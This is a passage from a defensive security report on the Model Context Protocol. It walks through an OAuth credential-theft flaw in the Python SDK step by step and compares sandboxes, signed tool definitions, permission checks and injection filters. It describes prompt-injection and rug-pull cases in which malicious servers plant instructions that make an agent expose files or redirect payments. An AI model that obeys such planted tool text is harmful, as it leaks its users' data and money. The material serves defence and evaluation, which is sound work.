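Both companies published their analyses before the final release, and each recommended the kind of product it sells. Akamai, which filters traffic on its way to a company's servers, recommends blocking attacks before they reach those servers. Backslash, which sells monitoring software for employees' computers, argues that only software on those computers can detect the new threats.

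The argument for monitoring employees' computers is strongest for local servers and MCP Apps. It is weaker for handles, because a client sends them to a remote server inside ordinary web requests. A gateway that reads the whole request can detect a handle but may not be able to determine whether the model got it from a malicious tool.

Pik is also wrong about Roots, a feature that lets a client tell a server which folders to use. Pik writes that Roots "no longer exists" and that the protocol has therefore lost its means of keeping AI agents out of private files. The maintainers' list of changes only deprecates Roots, so it will keep working for at least twelve months, but new programs shouldn't adopt it. Körbächer describes its folders as ones the client "exposed or recommended", which suggests that Roots guides servers more than it restricts them.

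The article's main example is an agent that opened 340 unrelated files, including some with passwords, while preparing a usage report. This happened under the old protocol, and nobody had limited the agent's file access. The example shows why such limits matter, but it can't show that deprecating Roots made anything worse.

### The Python library's login flaw

In September 2026, the maintainers of the official Python library published an advisory about a flaw in how clients log in. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes the attack:

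1. The client connects to a malicious MCP server and asks which login service to use.
2. The server gives the address of a genuine login page but tells the client to exchange the resulting code at an address the attacker controls.
3. The user sees the real login page and approves the request.
4. The client sends the attacker the code, the application's long-lived secret, and a proof key that should have made a stolen code useless.
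5. The attacker uses them to get an access token from the real service.

Programs that log in automatically were at greater risk, because nobody had to approve anything. The maintainers rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for those programs and 6.5 for programs that required a person to sign in.

The flaw affected versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1. The 1.x versions use the November 2025 version of the protocol, according to Zuplo, a gateway software company, so the revision can't have caused the flaw. The security blog felixbillieres had described the same kind of attack in early 2026, when there was no fix. But someone counting flaws by disclosure date would place this one after the revision and might blame the new design.

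The revision didn't remove the flaw either. Zuplo notes that the 2.x line added the new check on the login service's name, but its first versions were still vulnerable. This is probably because a malicious server could give the genuine service's name alongside its own address for the exchange. The names would match, and the client would still send the credentials to the attacker.

The fix came out on September 7 in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. For the two automatic login methods, however, "upgrading changes nothing" until developers also specify the expected login service, according to the advisory. Version 1.30.0 issues a warning if they haven't, but Python hides that type of warning by default, so some developers probably upgraded and wrongly assumed they were safe.

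### Flaws disclosed since July

No publicly known attack has used a forged `requestState`, a stolen handle, mismatched headers or an MCP App. Kale repeated the two companies' predictions in September and stressed that the new features were already in use. Their use makes attacks possible but isn't evidence that any have happened. The flaws disclosed since the release are better evidence, and most of them have no clear connection to the new design.

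| Flaw | Affected versions | Connection with the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Python library sends login credentials to an attacker | 1.9.1 to 1.29.1, 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 | Older than the revision |
| TypeScript library accepts tokens meant for another service | 1.6.0 to 1.31.0, 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 | Older than the revision |
| TypeScript library sends one client's responses to another | 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 only | Possible |
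| OpenCode runs commands from a malicious server | 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 | None apparent |

The two TypeScript flaws are among five that the maintainers published on October 20, according to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026). The one that mixes up clients' responses is the most likely to have come with the revision, because it affects only the new server package. But the maintainers had also split the library into separate client and server packages, so that split, rather than the protocol, may have caused it. For three of the five flaws, developers must change their own code or settings as well as upgrade. This supports Akamai's argument that security now depends more on individual developers, although at least one of the three is older than the revision.

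OpenCode is a coding tool that connects to MCP servers. On Windows, it passed a login address supplied by the server to a command program without sanitizing it, much as mcp-remote had done in 2025. Its makers said malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026). They fixed the flaw on September 28 without issuing a CVE, so it would be missing from any count based on the CVE catalogue.

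Pik's claim that "handle hijacking replaces session hijacking" is a reasonable prediction of displacement, since a stolen handle could give an attacker much the same access as a stolen session identifier. But, as with the rest of MCP, there are no earlier counts of attacks, so any fall in session hijacking can't be measured.

Many servers also still use sessions. At the end of July, Zuplo found that most software built on the official Python and TypeScript libraries still relied on the 1.x versions. Attackers seeking session identifiers can keep attacking those servers. To detect a later shift in attacks from sessions to handles, researchers would have to record each attacked server's protocol version.

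## Choosing defences for agent tool systems

A company that uses MCP has to choose its defences before anyone has measured how often attackers move between the protocol's layers. It can still work out what each defence covers, where a blocked attacker could go next, and who has to act for the defence to work.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 threats to MCP systems, all of which someone has carried out in a laboratory or a real attack. Shen et al. identified them by examining what an attacker could control in each feature of the protocol. The table matches six common defences with some of these threats.

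| Defence | What it protects | What it leaves open | Who must act | Threats it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server login | Remote servers | Agents that log in properly and then follow an attacker's instruction | Server developers | Identity spoofing, tool reconnaissance |
| Sandbox | Users' computers | Misuse of files the server needs | Host makers or the company | Path traversal, excessive permissions |
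| Signed definitions | Tool descriptions | Descriptions that were malicious from the start | Publishers, registries, host makers | Rug pulls, missing integrity checks |
| Host permission checks | Tool calls | Harmful calls that the policy allows | Host makers and policy writers | Indirect prompt injection, tool chaining |
| Outgoing limits | Data leaving the network | Theft through a permitted service | Network administrators | Data exfiltration, lateral movement |
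| Injection filters | Text the model reads | Instructions that look like ordinary data | Host makers or gateway operators | Poisoned descriptions and content |

In a rug pull, a server's owner makes a harmful change after users have approved the server. The number of threats a defence addresses is a poor guide to its value, because some threats are much more common or harmful than others. Security products may also cover fewer threats than they appear to. Shen and colleagues write that five products together cover at most 18 of the 38 threats, but their table lists only ten.

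### Login for remote servers

When a server requires a login, the client sends an access token with every request, and the server refuses requests without a valid one. The Model Context Protocol also requires the server to check that the token was meant for it. Otherwise, a token that an employee obtained for a calendar service might give access to the order database.

Requiring a login matters most where strangers can reach a server, and the lack of one was the most common flaw in Kraishan's census. It doesn't protect a developer from a malicious local server. It also can't stop an agent that has logged in properly and then follows an instruction hidden in a customer's comment, because the request carries an employee's valid token.

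Narrow permissions limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with tokens that allow only low-risk actions, such as reading, and requesting more access when a task needs it. An attacker who steals a token that only allows reading orders can't use it to issue refunds.

### Sandboxes for local servers

A user who approves a tool call sees one request, but the local server behind it can usually read any file that the user can. With a sandbox, the operating system restricts the server to fewer files, such as those in a single project folder.

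Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, searched for tools that could expose files outside their proper area. They catalogued 21,097 servers, used automated code analysis to find suspicious tools, and put the candidates through three checks:

1. A harmful request without a sandbox had to succeed, normally by returning a planted secret.
2. A harmless request inside the sandbox had to work.
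3. The harmful request, repeated inside the sandbox, had to fail.

The 150 confirmed cases show that a sandbox can block this kind of theft without breaking the tool's normal function. They don't give a success rate for sandboxing, because a case counted only if the sandbox stopped it. One case was in Anthropic's Git server, where one tool could copy a file from outside the project into Git's records and another would then display it. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

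*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) tested a sandbox against servers that were malicious or had known flaws. The sandbox runs each server in a container with a list of permissions modelled on Android's. In one test, a server stole a login key when run without the sandbox. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with file access restricted as well, it couldn't read the key.

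On two public collections with 14 servers in total, the sandbox blocked nine attacks. It missed those that stayed within the permissions it had granted. In one missed attack, a server for telling the time also instructed the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server.

Bühler and colleagues had AI models draft permission lists from each server's code and report that 80.9 percent were correct, but that figure is based only on the judgments of developers of about 21 servers. They also compared the drafts for 48 servers with lists written by hand, and 28 matched exactly. Most errors were missing permissions, which would stop part of a server from working. A developer whose server breaks may switch the sandbox off, so a company needs someone who can correct the lists quickly.

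A company can run sandboxes on each developer's computer or on central machines. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) notes that local sandboxes respond faster but are harder to manage, and suggests running trusted servers locally and untrusted ones centrally.

### Signed and versioned tool definitions

The publisher signs a tool definition by using a private key to calculate a code, called a signature, from the tool's name, description and parameters. The publisher also gives the definition a version number, and the host records which version the user approved. If someone else alters the text, the signature no longer matches. If the publisher releases a new version, the host asks the user for approval again.

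Version checking defends against rug pulls. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes a demonstration in which a malicious server presented a harmless tool at installation. After the second use, the server switched to an instruction that made the AI application expose the user's WhatsApp messages. A host that checked versions would have asked for approval before accepting the new text.

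Shen and colleagues point to ETDI, a proposal that combines signed tool definitions with OAuth logins. Signing works only if publishers, registries and host makers all take part, but the public registry doesn't store tool definitions. A company can get some of the benefit on its own by saving a fingerprint of every approved definition and checking it against the current definition each time the server starts.

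A dishonest publisher can sign a malicious tool definition, so a signature doesn't make the definition safe. The program behind the tool can also change while its description stays the same. A sandbox may still limit the damage. In the AgentBound tests, the sandbox stopped a server that, after three calls, rewrote a tool's description to make the model read a configuration file.

### Permission checks in the host

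A host can run a separate program that checks every proposed tool call against a policy before the call runs. The policy might allow order searches but refuse refunds, or accept a bank account number only if the user supplied it. Hidden text may cause the model to propose a refund, but it doesn't change the policy.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attacks in which an AI model revised each hidden instruction over six rounds, knowing only how often earlier versions had worked. With no defence, the attacks succeeded 52.4 percent of the time against an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. Progent, which restricts an agent to the tool calls its task requires, cut this to 7.7 percent. Progent and two other systems that limit the agent's actions, DRIFT and ROPE, kept the rate at or below 11 percent in every group of tasks.

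These checks also stop some legitimate work. Progent and ROPE lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by up to 7 percentage points, while DRIFT lowered it by 18 points with GPT-4o-mini and 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE, so its results need an independent test.

Progent has had a small adaptive evaluation. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) ran Progent with a weak open model, and attack success fell from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. An attack written with the defence in mind did no better, succeeding 2.6 percent of the time, but they tried only one template for it.

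A policy can't block a harmful action that it has to permit. If an employee lets the agent pay any bill that arrives, the agent may pay a forged one. Asking the employee to approve each payment may not help for long, because people get used to clicking "yes". Shen and colleagues list this approval fatigue as a separate threat.

*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) gives the host a central role because all communication passes through it, but also advises users to inspect the source code of local servers. Few users have the time or skill to do that, so a company with many developers would do better to have one person check each server for everyone.

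### Limits on where data may be sent

An outgoing proxy or firewall can restrict a server to a list of approved addresses. Network administrators can add one without changing the server, and it still works after an attacker has taken the server over. AgentBound's address list stopped the stolen key from leaving and also blocked two tampered servers, one for maps and one for weather, that had replaced the real service's address with another.

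Attackers can also send data through an approved service. The NSA describes GitHub tools that could read a user's private projects and write to public ones. A company whose developers need GitHub can't block its address, so it has to restrict which projects each tool may read and write.

### Filters and attackers who adapt

A filter scans tool descriptions and outputs for text that looks like an instruction to the model, then removes or blocks it. Filters are easy to add to an existing system, but Ma and colleagues found that filters did much worse once attackers could adapt. The table gives attack success rates against GPT-4o-mini, with DRIFT for comparison.

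| Defence | Type | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits on actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4 percent of the time against an undefended agent. PIGuard prevented a little under half of these successful attacks, while Progent prevented about 85 percent. PIGuard and ProtectAI also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed.

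All three filters performed worst when the user left the choice of action open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. Attacks then succeeded 46 to 54 percent of the time. An attacker's text can pass as one more item on the list, so it doesn't have to look like an instruction to the model.

More determined attackers do better still. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and against users seeking forbidden answers, using large amounts of computing power and a contest with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences had originally been reported to hold attack success close to zero, but these attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

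Newer models resist simple attacks better. Even without a defence, the fixed attacks worked only 0.3 percent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5. But *INFUSE* (2026), which covers 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, found that greater capability doesn't by itself make an agent robust. In those tests, filters designed for chat worked poorly on text planted in the material an agent reads, and the most effective single defence was stricter instructions to the model.

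An attacker who rewords a blocked instruction is using a new method against the same target. A company that tests its filter only on known attacks will miss this kind of displacement.

### What the official guidance leaves to developers

The NSA and the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) agree on sandboxing local servers, restricting outgoing connections, and giving each program as little access as possible, but they differ on how much they require. Under the MCP guidance, a client that offers one-click installation of local servers must show the exact command and get the user's consent, and servers must reject tokens issued for other services. The guidance only recommends sandboxing, so a client can obey every binding rule and still run local servers with full access to the user's files.

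The NSA goes further on monitoring, recommending that organisations filter tool outputs, log every call with its exact parameters, and regularly scan the company network for unprotected or unauthorised MCP servers. MCP's own guidance has no section on prompt injection or signed tool definitions. The NSA recommends signing messages and giving them expiry times, which helps against tampering and replayed requests. But that wouldn't stop a rug pull, because the server's signature on the changed tool description would be valid.

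The NSA published its guidance in May 2026, before the July revision, so only MCP's guidance covers the handles that replaced sessions.

Both documents leave the most specific decisions to developers and companies: which folders a server needs, which addresses it may contact, and which calls a person should approve. A general document can't settle these, but host makers could at least ship restrictive defaults.

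### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a company has one remote server, twenty developers who run local servers, and $60,000 to spend. All the figures in this example are invented. Each year, 80 attackers start with the remote server and 20 start with the developers. Without defences, half of the attacks on the server succeed. An attack on the developers reaches all twenty, and each has a 1 percent chance of letting it in. The chance that at least one does is:

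1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18 percent

The company could spend its whole budget on a login with short-lived tokens and narrow permissions, which would cut the attack success rate at the server from 50 to 2 percent. Or it could spend $20,000 each on a simpler login, sandboxes and host permission checks. The simpler login would let 8 percent of attacks on the server succeed. The other two defences would cut each developer's risk to 0.25 percent, so the chance that at least one developer lets an attack in would fall to about 5 percent.

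Some of the attackers that the login stops will then target the developers. The table shows how many attacks succeed each year, depending on what share of the stopped attackers do this.

| Share of blocked attackers who move | Everything on login | Money spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 20% | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| 40% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 60% | 9.4 | 8.4 |
| 100% | 12.2 | 9.0 |

The login alone is better if fewer than 40 percent of blocked attackers move, and spreading the money is better if more do. Either plan is far better than doing nothing, which would allow about 44 successful attacks. Even if every blocked attacker moved, the login would still prevent most of the harm.

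The 40 percent threshold is sensitive to the other assumptions. If the simpler login let in 10 percent of attacks instead of 8, about 69 percent of blocked attackers would have to move before spreading became the better choice. If it let in 5 percent, spreading would be better even if nobody moved. Spreading would also be better, however many attackers moved, if a break-in at a developer's computer did twice as much damage as one at the server. But developers who all use the same local servers don't have independent risks, so the 18 percent may be too high, and a lower figure would favour login alone.

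The company won't know the share in advance. It could buy the simpler login first and hold back some money until it sees where attackers go, as the defender does in the iterated weakest link model. That works only if the company would notice attacks on the layers it hasn't defended.

### What to record before and after a change

The company should count attempts as well as successes, because successes are usually too rare to reveal a shift. Suppose it spends everything on protecting login, and 40 percent of the blocked attackers move elsewhere. Attempts against the developers rise from 20 to about 35 a year, an increase of roughly twice the standard deviation expected from chance. Successes rise from 3.6 to 6.4, an increase of less than one standard deviation.

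| Layer | Attempts to record | Successes to record |
|---|---|---|
| Remote server | Requests with missing or invalid tokens | Calls by strangers or with stolen tokens |
| Local servers | Requests for files outside permitted folders | Secrets read, or decoy keys used |
| Tool definitions | Unapproved changes | Harmful calls that followed a change |
| Host | Calls outside the policy | Calls that ran with an attacker's parameters |
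| Outgoing connections | Connections to unlisted addresses | Company data that reached an attacker |

Tests of a defence have to use the same definition of attack success throughout. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) scored the same test runs in two ways. Attack success was 21.7 percent when any use of the attacker's chosen tool counted, but 1.2 percent when the tool's parameters also had to match the attacker's aim. A company that switched from the first method to the second after installing a defence would record a large drop in attack success even if the defence did nothing.

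Detection also has to stay the same. A new sandbox starts recording forbidden file requests only when it is installed, so attempts will seem to jump from zero. To get a baseline, the company can first run the sandbox and the host's policy for a few months in a mode that records violations without blocking them. Developers remain exposed during that time, so this makes sense only for defences the company wasn't going to switch on immediately.

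Logs should also include the number of tool calls, active developers and installed servers, since attack attempts may rise just because people use MCP more. The company should keep any malicious code it finds, which may show whether the same attackers have moved to another layer. The logs need protection too, and passwords and card numbers should be removed from them.

The company could compare its figures with those from similar companies that haven't changed their defences. This would be better than giving sandboxes to ten developers first and comparing them with the other ten, because attackers might move from the first group to the second, which would make the sandboxes look more effective than they are. The company should keep recording for at least a year or two after the change, because attackers who need a new exploit may take that long to move.
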